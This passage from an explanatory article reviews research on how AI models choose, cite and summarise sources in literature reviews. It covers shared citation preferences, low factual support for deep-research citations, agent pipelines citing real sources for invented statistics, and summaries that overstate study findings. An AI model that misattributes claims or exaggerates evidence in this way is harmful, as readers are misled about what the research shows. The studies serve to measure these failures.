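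| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 0.0129 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 0.0127 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 0.0120 | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 0.0091 | 0 |

Every model's choices were far from random. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the twelve papers it chose most often almost every time they appeared. By the index, GPT-5 mini's citations were as concentrated as if it had shared them equally among 64 papers, while random choice would give 110. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cited 20 of the 120 papers. If each paper had a random one-in-three chance of being cited each time it appeared, the probability that a paper appearing 30 times would go uncited is (2/3)³⁰, or about one in 190,000.

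The problem does not seem to fade as models improve, either. The smaller and older models were generally closest to random choice, although the order among the stronger ones was mixed. The test predates the strongest models available in December 2026.

### One preference in eleven models

The models also largely favored the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper, and compared these 120 values between models. On a scale where 1 means identical preferences and 0 means unrelated ones, models from the same company scored 0.77 to 0.83. Models from different companies scored not much lower, at 0.63 to 0.70.

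All eleven models cited the same paper from a panel in 2.5% of cases, and none cited it in 19%. If they had chosen independently, all eleven would have cited it about five times in a million, and none would have cited it about once in a hundred. The researchers call this agreement citation monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop.

A user might try to reduce this concentration by combining reviews from several models. Two lists of ten papers, drawn at random from the 120, share 0.83 papers on average (10 × 10 ÷ 120). Two reviews by the same model shared about 1.33. Mixing reviews from all eleven models lowered this only to about 1.19, removing 28% of the excess over chance. Mixing cancels the preferences that differ between models but leaves the ones they share. The best combination, which used only the three models that concentrated least, still left 55% of the excess.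 The best single model left 60%, so choosing that model did nearly as much as using the best combination.

GPT-5 mini's preference for certain papers comes almost entirely from their titles and abstracts. When the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different record, with another surname, another year and a place in other panels, the preference moved with the text. Rewording every abstract without changing its meaning hardly affected the preference. Titles and abstracts accounted for about 90% of the variation in how often the model cited a paper. The invented surname and year accounted for another 5%, mostly due to the surname, even though surnames were drawn at random and carried no information about the paper.

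The models tended to cite papers about how distillation works and to pass over papers that apply it, for example to speech. They often cited *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* but rarely cited a paper on detecting objects in three dimensions. A simple count of method words and application words in the text predicts part of this pattern (a correlation of 0.54). The researchers chose those words after seeing the results, so the description is only approximate.

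### Bias or good taste

The eleven models might favor the same papers because they share a bias or because those papers are the right ones to cite. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the same panels to eight researchers who knew the field. The experts' twelve most-cited papers received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% under random choice. For the models, this share ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts only had to select papers, while the models also had to write, but the models' citations were just as concentrated when they only had to list papers.

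The experts' choices on one half of the panels did not predict their choices on the other half (a correlation of 0.03, against 0.86 to 0.95 for the models). Choosing papers at random would also show no source-selection bias, so the result does not establish that the experts chose with unbiased judgement. One person completed 41 of the 53 panels, which meant going through 1,230 abstracts, many of them repeatedly, and fatigue may have made the choices erratic. The annotator may instead have built a different argument from each panel and picked the papers that suited it, which would be sensible but would also look random in the totals. Having eight experts each complete every panel could have settled this. The researchers treat the result as an upper limit on the strength of any shared expert preference, about 7.5% of the average model's, and not as proof that the experts had none.

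The experts may also have had little to agree on because the researchers excluded classics, which any competent reader would include, and obscure papers, which any competent reader would leave out. Among 120 respectable, moderately well-known papers, perhaps no selection of ten is much better than another. That would make the experts' disagreement reasonable and the models' strong, shared ranking unjustified.

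The models' apparent neglect of applied work may partly reflect the prompt, which asked for a text about "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning" in general. An author with ten references for so broad a subject has good reason to prefer papers on the method to a paper on one application. Testing a second topic, or a prompt about applications, would show whether the preference changes with the question. It would count as source-selection bias only if it stayed the same.

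The limit of ten references matters too. In a pilot without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices did not differ measurably from random ones. A model that can cite nearly every paper has little opportunity to show a preference. The limit is not extreme compared with real reviews, though. The author with room for 20 of 60 studies on school start times must also leave out two-thirds, and a survey writer who starts with thousands of candidates must leave out far more.

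Some evidence suggests that the models may have absorbed the reputations of these papers in training, though they saw no citation counts. In a further part of the experiment, eight models from OpenAI and Google chose from pools to which the researchers kept adding papers written by the models. The models still agreed well with one another on the real papers (0.68), but much less on the generated ones (0.20). If they shared a general sense of what makes a good paper, they should have agreed on the new papers too. However, the generated papers may have been too much alike to rank, and the rewording test cannot rule out that a model recognizes a known paper by its content.

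Better evidence would need a measure of quality that does not depend on citations, such as Cochrane reviewers' ratings of how likely each medical trial's methods are to distort its result. A researcher could give a model a set of trials that all qualify for the same Cochrane review, limit the number it may cite, and see whether it tends to choose the sounder ones. Experts should do the same task, and some should repeat it with the same trials. Their choices can serve as a standard for the models only if they make the same choices the second time. If they do, but differ from each other, their choices reflect individual judgement, which the models' uniform choices would replace.

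Changing the result in an abstract, so that the same trial reports a benefit in one version and no effect in the other, would be just as useful. The experiments described here varied names, status and wording but not the finding, so they don't show whether models have the same bias toward positive results that Duyx and colleagues measured in people, which is the bias most likely to make a review wrong. A last test would be to write the same review twice, once from the papers a model tends to select and once from the ones it tends to leave out. If the conclusions match, the selection mainly affects which authors get credit, but if they differ, it also affects what readers believe.

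## Whether the cited work supports the sentence

A review can find the right papers, choose well among them and still misreport their results. The review of school start times, for example, cites Dahl for a rise in grades, but Dahl measured only sleep. The reference list doesn't show this error, so someone has to open the paper and compare it with the sentence.

### The steps of a check

To measure citation support, researchers split the text into claims, pair each claim with its citation, obtain the source, and decide whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. A model judge, a language model that grades texts in place of a human reader, usually does most of this work. The choices at every step affect the result.

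Suppose a review states that later school starts gave pupils more sleep and raised their grades, and cites Dahl, which supports only the claim about sleep. One checker might count the whole sentence as supported and score it 100%, while another might count it as unsupported and score it 0%. A third might split it into two claims and score it 50%.

Pairing is harder when a sentence has several citations. If the review also cites Okoro, and Okoro measured grades, each paper supports only half the sentence, but together they support all of it. A checker that tests each paper separately against the full sentence will record two failures for a correct statement. A citation at the end of a paragraph is also ambiguous, because the writer may have meant it for the last sentence or the whole paragraph.

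The checker next needs the source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links cited by ten chatbots and research agents from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% did not open, including 3–13% that had no record in the Internet Archive and had probably never existed. In a second test, on three newer models, 7–17% of the links led to sites that block automated visitors, mainly academic publishers such as ScienceDirect. Nearly all such pages open in an ordinary browser. A program that counts them as missing will therefore wrongly flag journal articles more often than other sources, and literature reviews cite mostly journal articles. Even when a page opens, it may contain only the abstract.

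The last step is a judgement, and some cases are borderline. A source may report the same finding for a smaller group, or with more doubt, than the sentence does. Some researchers put such cases in a separate category, and others make the judge answer yes or no.

### Working links and missing support

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. A program without a language model extracted the citations and paired them with sentences. The researchers then tested whether each link opened, and model judges decided whether the page was on the sentence's topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. The table shows seven of the 11 commercial models.

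| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

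All 11 commercial models scored above 94% for working links and above 80% for citing pages on the right topic, but only 39–77% for factual support. A reader who clicks on a citation will therefore usually reach a working page about the right subject, but that page may not support the sentence. Newer models were not clearly better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 lower than GPT-5.2. The test predates the strongest models of December 2026.

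Each model may have answered only about 30 questions, rather than 130. Onweller and colleagues also report how often each model produced a report with citations, and all these rates are multiples of one thirtieth (83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, for example). Several of them would be impossible with 130 questions per model.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as searches. Factual support fell as the limit rose.

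| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points. Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload, since an agent with more sources has more chances to mix them up. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Every percentage reported could come from fewer than 150 citations, so each setting may have been tested on only one or a few reports. GPT-5.4 also scored higher in the main test (47.7%), where the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, than it did in this experiment at any limit of 10 or more.

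Another possible explanation is that the framework tests each cited page separately against the whole sentence. An agent that has read more will probably write more sentences that combine sources, and a sentence that correctly combines two sources can fail both tests, like the one that cites Dahl and Okoro.

Three other choices probably lower the scores. The topic judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues give no limit for the factual support judge, but if it had the same limit, it would count a result that appears late in a long article as absent.

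The second choice in the framework is to apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences of background and a fourth that reports a trial and cites it. If the trial supports only the fourth sentence, the paragraph scores 25%, even though its one citation is correct. The rule is right when a writer means the closing citation to cover the whole passage, as some do.

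The judge gives a zero if the source contradicts the facts or doesn't contain them, or if the judge is uncertain. A score of 48% therefore means the judge could confirm 48% of the pairs, and the other 52% may include many correct sentences. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it was right.

### Why other tests report more support

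In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Du, Xu and colleagues found much higher support. They had specialists write 100 research tasks in 22 fields and collected the systems' reports in April and May 2025. Citation accuracy, the share of cited statements that the cited page supports, was 78% for OpenAI Deep Research, 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, 84% for Grok Deeper Search and 90% for Perplexity Deep Research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary web search reached 94%. Some systems scored much lower, such as Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro at 39%. Researchers still use this measure, for example in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026).

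Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from this same benchmark and tested mostly newer models, so weaker models probably don't explain the gap. Differences between the agents may explain part of it, since Du and colleagues tested finished commercial products and Onweller and colleagues ran the models in their own setup. The two studies also count statements differently. The judge in DeepResearch Bench first extracts the statements that come with a link, so a background sentence without one can be left out instead of being assigned a citation. It then merges repeated statements of the same fact and checks whether the linked page gives sufficient evidence for each.

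The judge's mistakes explain little of the 80% figure. On 100 pairs that people had also checked, it accepted 96% of the supported statements and 8% of the unsupported ones. If only half of all statements had support, it would accept 52% of them (0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 8%), far below 80%.

How a study treats partial support matters more. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a judge score each pair of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They report the share of pairs with full support and the average score. The full-support share minus the average score gives the share with no support, and the remaining pairs have partial support.

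| System (2025) | Full | Partial | None | Full or partial | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% | 86% | – |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% | 91% | 81% |

Gemini's support is 55% or 91% depending on whether partial matches count, so a strict judge and a lenient one can score the same reports more than 30 points apart. For OpenAI and Perplexity, the share with at least partial support is close to the figure in DeepResearch Bench, which suggests that its yes-or-no judge accepts many partial matches. This comparison is rough because the questions differed and the companies may have changed their products between the tests.

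### Where errors enter a chain of agents

Scores also depend on whether one counts citations or sentences. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 50 questions for AI-Q, an open-source deep research system from Nvidia. AI-Q's citation precision was 88%, but its citation recall was 65%, so about a third of the sentences that needed a source lacked adequate citations, which precision alone would not show.

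Hirsch and colleagues wanted to find out which part of such a system causes the errors. They studied AI-Q and two other open-source systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from this material, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters. The team compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and distinguished four errors:

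- **Hallucination:** the agent's material does not fully support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited material:** the sentence repeats a note that came without a source.
- **Missing citation:** the note had a source, but the agent dropped it.
- **Incomplete citation:** the sentence combines several sources and cites only some of them.

One of AI-Q's researcher agents wrote, for example, that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The release supports the investment figure but not the percentage, which came from two other documents that the agent had read but did not cite.

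The researchers then traced each faulty sentence in the final reports back through the chain, using 20 questions.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's reports were in the citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers could not look up, instead of the original documents. TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, often cited a real source for an invented statistic.

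The figures for the orchestrator partly reflect the tracing method. The trace starts from the final report and stops at the first agent whose sentence fails the check, so if an orchestrator drops a citation from a sentence that a researcher had already distorted, the trace attributes the error only to the orchestrator. AI-Q's researchers made errors in 71% of their sampled sentences and its orchestrator in 31%, yet the trace attributes only 15% of the errors in the final reports to the researchers.

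Agents made few errors when they condensed a single document. In MS-Agent's one-page summaries, 0.9% of sentences had errors, and 3.8% of the excerpts that AI-Q took from single pages had lost necessary context. When AI-Q's search tool summarized all the results of a query together, 62% of the sentences had errors. Different models did these tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that errors arise mainly when a system merges sources, as a literature review must do throughout.

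Hirsch and colleagues tried two ways to improve AI-Q's citations. Giving the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall from 65% to 70% and precision from 88% to 94%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information also raised recall to 70%, and raised precision to 91%. The standard errors for recall are about four points, so the five-point gain could be partly due to chance. GPT-5 mini (2025) was the judge in all these measurements, and it chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

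### Summaries that claim more than the study did

A sentence can also cite the right study and exaggerate its result. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 70B (2024) called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A lenient judge would probably accept this because the trial did find an effect, but the summary omits the dose, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo.

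*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for exaggerated conclusions in 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles, written by ten models released up to early 2025. A conclusion counted as generalized if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. Generalized conclusions were more common in every model's summaries of those abstracts, except Claude 2's.

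| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 89% | 93% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek (tested in 2025) | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 41% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 40% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 (2023) | 19% | – |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, for reasons that remain unclear. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

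These percentages probably overstate the harm, because Peters and Chin-Yee count a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralization, and many careful reviewers would make the same change. For the four oldest models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number of shifts from past to present tense under every prompt, so tense may have decided the classification. The researchers also did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The comparison with human experts is sounder because the same criteria applied to models and experts, although a house style that prefers the past tense would favor the experts.

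Evidence on newer models is indirect and mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) is the more reassuring study. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025) answered questions about cancer research papers, and the researchers found no invented or distorted information in 75 answers, though the true rate could still be about 4%. The models did omit information that experts had included, and a summary can exaggerate a study's findings just by omitting its limits.

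*Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that two leading models interpret unqualified statements, such as "later starts improve sleep", more broadly than scientists may intend. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that a model rated the main result of papers in some fields as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. Review systems that work from abstracts may therefore exaggerate findings even if they report the abstracts faithfully. Neither study repeats the 2025 test, so it remains open whether the strongest models of December 2026 still overgeneralize.

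### How often people misreport sources

Human authors make these mistakes too. Medical researchers call them quotation errors, even when the author paraphrases. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations in medical texts. They estimate that 16.9% of citations misreport the source in some way and 8.0% contain a major error, which usually means the source does not support the claim at all. A minor error might be "42 patients" where the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not fallen since the 1980s.

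*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier version of this analysis, gave 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for major ones. The newer estimates are lower because the calculation changed. Many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, but each reference is cited 1.56 times on average, so there are more citations than references. With the new method, the 28 studies in the 2015 analysis give 17.0% for all errors. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction, which lowered its estimate from 24.1% to 14.5%. The correction may be too large, because the error rate was 21.5% in studies that had counted the citations themselves, compared with 12.7% in those where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the count.

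The human and AI rates are only roughly comparable. The closest match is with Fan and colleagues, who separate partial support from no support. Across their four AI systems, 9–22% of claims had no support, compared with a major error rate of 8% in medical texts. The share of claims without full support was 29–45%, compared with 17% for errors of any kind in medical texts. At face value, the AI systems of 2025 did worse than medical authors.

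However, editors and referees had worked on most of the human texts, while the AI reports were first drafts. People checked the human citations, while a model judge checked the AI citations, mostly against web pages. The studies of human citations rarely examined review articles, and many count citing a review for a finding that first appeared elsewhere as an error. Their results vary so much that Baethge and Jergas estimate a new study of human authors could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate of 23% in the test by Onweller and colleagues is well within that range. For a fair comparison, the same raters would have to check human and AI reviews of the same questions without knowing which was which. Running published reviews through the model judges would also show how many failures come from the judging method.

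### Checking thirty citations by hand

A reader can estimate the error rate of a single review by checking 30 of its citations against the cited papers. To choose them, the reader numbers every citation, including repeated citations of the same work, and draws 30 with a random number generator. Choosing citations that look suspicious or are easy to open would bias the result. The reader should decide in advance how to treat partial support, and should read each paper's results section as well as its abstract. Papers that the reader can't obtain belong in a separate count, because replacing them with open-access papers would change the sample.

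Suppose three of the 30 citations fail. The estimated error rate is 10%, but a sample this small leaves a wide margin. The simplest formula for a 95% interval would give −1% to 21%, and a negative error rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a failure rate *p* in a sample of *n*, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

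If 3 of the 30 citations checked are wrong, the confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3.5% to 26%. That range includes the 17% that Baethge and Jergas found for medical authors, so the reader can't tell from this check whether the review is more or less accurate than a typical journal article. To estimate an error rate near 10% to within five percentage points either way, the reader would need to check about 140 citations.

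A reader who checks a random sample of 30 citations and finds no errors can rule out error rates well above 10%, but not a rate close to 10%. If one citation in ten were wrong, the sample would still contain no errors with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

Checking thirty citations is enough to detect a very bad review, though. If 40% of a review's citations were wrong, a random sample of thirty would include three or fewer wrong ones only about once in 3,000 times. A random sample may miss the few sentences on which the review's conclusion depends, so the reader should check the citations for those sentences too, but leave them out of the estimate of the error rate.

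## Describing, weighing and disputing sources

A sentence can cite the right paper and report it correctly but still tell the reader almost nothing. For example, "Imre examines school start times and grades" would pass every check of whether the paper supports it, but it leaves out what Imre found. Sentences that say less pass these checks more easily because they make fewer claims that the paper could fail to support.

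### From naming a study to judging it

Researchers who study related-work sections distinguish informative sentences, which give details of an earlier work, from indicative ones, which show how the cited works relate. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) lists missing connections between works and weak synthesis as faults in these sections. The table shows the sentence about Imre developing from a bare mention into a comparison with Okoro that includes a judgment. The details of both studies are invented.

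| What the writer does | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Names the topic | Imre examines school start times and grades. |
| States the finding | Imre found no change in grades when schools started an hour later. |
| Reports the method | Imre assigned 60 schools at random to a later start or the usual one, and found no difference in grades after a year. |
| Reports a disagreement | Imre found no difference in grades, whereas Okoro found a rise. |
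| Judges between the studies | Okoro found that grades rose after one school changed its hours, but had no other school to compare it with. Imre assigned 60 schools at random and found no difference, so Okoro's school probably improved for another reason. |
| Connects them to the field | Later starts give pupils more sleep, as Dahl showed, but grades rise only in studies without a comparison group, such as Okoro's. |

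A writer can usually produce the first two sentences from an abstract. The fifth requires knowledge of both papers' methods and ends with a claim that neither paper makes. A citation checker would probably mark that claim as unsupported, so tuning a system to score well on citation support may lead it to write sentences like those near the top of the table.

Systematic reviewers do part of the weighing with arithmetic. In the simplest method, the weight of a study is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how much the result could vary by chance. Suppose Okoro reports a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 3, and Imre a gain of 0 with a standard error of 1. The weights are 1/9 and 1, and the combined estimate is

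(6 × 1/9 + 0 × 1) ÷ (1/9 + 1) = 0.6

A plain average would give 3. The formula weights studies only by precision, so it doesn't account for Okoro's missing comparison group, and it would give a large weight to a large study with a bad design. The reviewer has to judge the design separately.

### How often models dispute a source

A writer's judgement is easiest to see where the writer disagrees with a source. *Citing Less Critically*, from September 2026, measured how often models express such disagreement. The researchers removed 63,944 sentences containing citations, one at a time, from 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on natural language processing. A model saw the sentences just before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, conference and year, and the number of works the missing sentence had cited. It then had to write a replacement and name real papers to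 cite, from memory. The conference papers all appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the missing sentences.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the human-written and generated sentences. A supporting citation uses a work as evidence or as a basis for the new paper. A contrasting citation disputes the work, or presents it as a competing approach or a baseline that the new paper improves on. All other citations are mentions. By these labels, 21% of the human citations were supporting, 19% were contrasting and 60% were mentions.

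| Writer | Contrasting citations | Critical passages that stayed critical |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 13% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 11% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 11% | 35% |

One paper, for example, cited evidence that language models lack a working "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap in the text with a sentence saying that models can show this ability, and cited a different paper.

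Some of these changes are wrong guesses. Nothing in the sentences around that gap suggests a dispute, and a human expert might have missed it too. The researchers did not give people the same task, so we don't know how many critical passages an expert would have restored. But guessing does not explain why the errors lean towards support. A writer who guessed at random in the human proportions would turn about 21% of contrasting sentences into supporting ones, and about 19% of supporting sentences into contrasting ones. The models did the first 12.5–31% of the time and the second only 4–8%. Five of the six models also wrote more supporting citations than people did (41% for GPT-5.1), although the safest guess was a mention.

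The pattern does not seem to come from the labelling model, because it also appeared when three people labelled a small sample of human sentences and GPT-5.1's replacements. By majority vote, contrasting citations fell from 26% in the human sentences to 18% in the replacements, while supporting citations rose from 37% to 55%.

The models also disputed different papers than people did. People's contrasting citations went to their most recent and least-cited sources, which were just over two years old on average. The models' contrasting citations went to papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older, a wider gap than for supporting citations or mentions. This is partly because models are trained before the newest work is published, but the gap was still widest for contrasting citations when the researchers counted only works from before 2024. A review written this way would dispute positions that the field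 may already have abandoned.

The models' preference for famous papers followed a different pattern. It was strongest when they supported a claim, where DeepSeek's sources had about 4.5 times as many citations as people's. It was weakest in contrasting sentences, where Claude and Qwen chose less-cited papers than people did. The paper's abstract, however, describes both tendencies as strongest in contrasting citations.

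These results are better evidence about the models' writing habits than about their reviewing, because the models had not read the papers and so had no grounds for disputing them. In a sample where a third of the human citations were contrasting, GPT-5.1's share stayed at 10–11% whether it saw two neighbouring sentences, the full paragraph, or the paragraph plus the paper's abstract. Live web search made no difference either, though a model can find a paper in a search without reading it closely enough to criticize it.

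The contrasting category also covers more than criticism. A conference paper usually presents a new method and has to explain which rival methods it beats, while a literature review often has no method of its own, so 19% is not a target for reviews. The results for discussion sections may be more relevant, because authors use those sections to argue about what findings mean. People wrote contrasting citations more often in discussions than in the average section, while every model wrote them less often there than its own average.

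### Weighing studies of unequal strength

A fairer test is to give the model the studies and ask what conclusion they support. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, drew 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, a collection they call MedEvidence. The possible answers are that a treatment makes an outcome higher, lower or no different, that the effect is uncertain, or that the data are insufficient. The models received the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had used, with full texts for 114 of the 329 articles and abstracts for the rest. DeepSeek V3 (2024) did best of the 24 models, with 62% correct, and GPT-4.1 (2025) scored 60%.

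The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and their accuracy fell with Cochrane's rating of the evidence. One question concerned a study that compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case. Cochrane's reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many test results for staff were missing and the margin of error was wide. All 24 models got this wrong, although the full text was available. DeepSeek V3 repeated the study's conclusion that there was no significant difference.

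In another case, DeepSeek V3 concluded that a drug reduced fatigue because the improvement was significant in the drug group but not in the placebo group. That pattern does not show that the groups differed, and Cochrane found that they did not. All the other models also got this question wrong.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source agreed with Cochrane's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this gap as a lack of scepticism towards the sources, but DeepSeek V3 also determined which sources agreed. A source counted as agreeing if the model reached Cochrane's answer from that source alone, so a study that the model misread counted as disagreeing. For questions with only one source, the comparison is close to checking the model's answer against another of its own answers. The decline with Cochrane's ratings is better evidence because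 the model did not produce those ratings.

In a successor from June 2026, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, the agents also have to find the studies. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked them to write a one-paragraph conclusion on the question of each of 268 recent Cochrane reviews, and blocked access to the reviews. The researchers split each conclusion into single facts, compared these with Cochrane's, and combined precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o3-deep-research (2025) did best in the main test, with 0.34, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) reached 0.41.

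The low scores are due more to synthesis than to search. Jung and colleagues examined 20 of the agents' logs and found synthesis errors in 18, such as overstating evidence that was "very uncertain", but errors in finding or choosing sources in only six. They also tested three consumer services without blocking anything. Even OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that did best of the three, contradicted the Cochrane review at least once in 51% of its conclusions.

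The absolute scores are hard to interpret. Cochrane's own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers, but a second team of experts working from the same studies would surely score lower, and nobody has measured by how much. A true statement also counts against an agent if the Cochrane review doesn't contain it. Two doctors who checked a sample of the statements for precision agreed on 69% of them.

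Smaller studies also find that combining evidence is the difficult part. Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026), in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, tested models on screening, extraction, analysis and synthesis, and performance fell most in interpretation and in synthesis across sources. *MedMeta* (2026), using 81 medical meta-analyses, reports that models often fail to reject factually wrong evidence. Asking a model directly for a quality rating does not reliably solve the problem. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which people and models agreed on a study's overall risk of bias 61% of the time, and notes that results vary with the field, the model and the prompt.

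### Comparison and criticism in generated surveys

Outside medicine there is rarely an agreed conclusion to compare a review with, so researchers rate the text instead. In *DeepSurvey-Bench*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) generated surveys with three systems (AutoSurvey, SurveyX and SurveyForge), running each on three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3). Three newer models rated the surveys from 1 to 5 on criteria including in-depth comparison, which means setting out the strengths and weaknesses of different methods, and critical analysis, which means explaining why the methods differ.

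| Measure | Generated surveys | Human surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4.05–4.67 | 4.85 |
| Structure | 4.15–4.41 | 4.80 |
| Fluency | 4.00–4.24 | 4.75 |
| In-depth comparison | 3.18–3.62 | 4.56 |
| Critical analysis | 3.15–3.63 | 4.70 |

The generated surveys score close to the human ones on coverage but about a point or more lower on comparison and criticism. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers chose the human surveys. They had annotators rate 446 human surveys on comparison, criticism and five related qualities, and kept the 178 with high ratings. They did not select for coverage, structure or fluency in this way. This selection inflates the human lead on the measures where it is largest, and a fair number of the 268 rejected human surveys may be no more critical than the generated ones.

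### Why the treatment is shallow

One explanation is that most earlier systems read only abstracts, because language models could not take in longer texts, according to *Select, Read, and Write* (2025). An abstract may not mention that a study had no comparison group, and a model that relies on the abstract can also criticize a study wrongly. In a test on 58 information science articles, reported in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), ChatGPT sometimes inferred limitations from the abstract that the full paper had addressed.

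Full texts help less than this suggests. ChatGPT gave the same 58 articles higher scores when given the full texts, but its scores agreed no better with the experts'. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) also found higher scores for full texts, and suggests that models may treat a long description of methods as a sign that the methods are good. In MedEvidence, the stronger models usually gained a little from full texts (4.8 percentage points for DeepSeek R1), while many of the weakest did better with abstracts alone.

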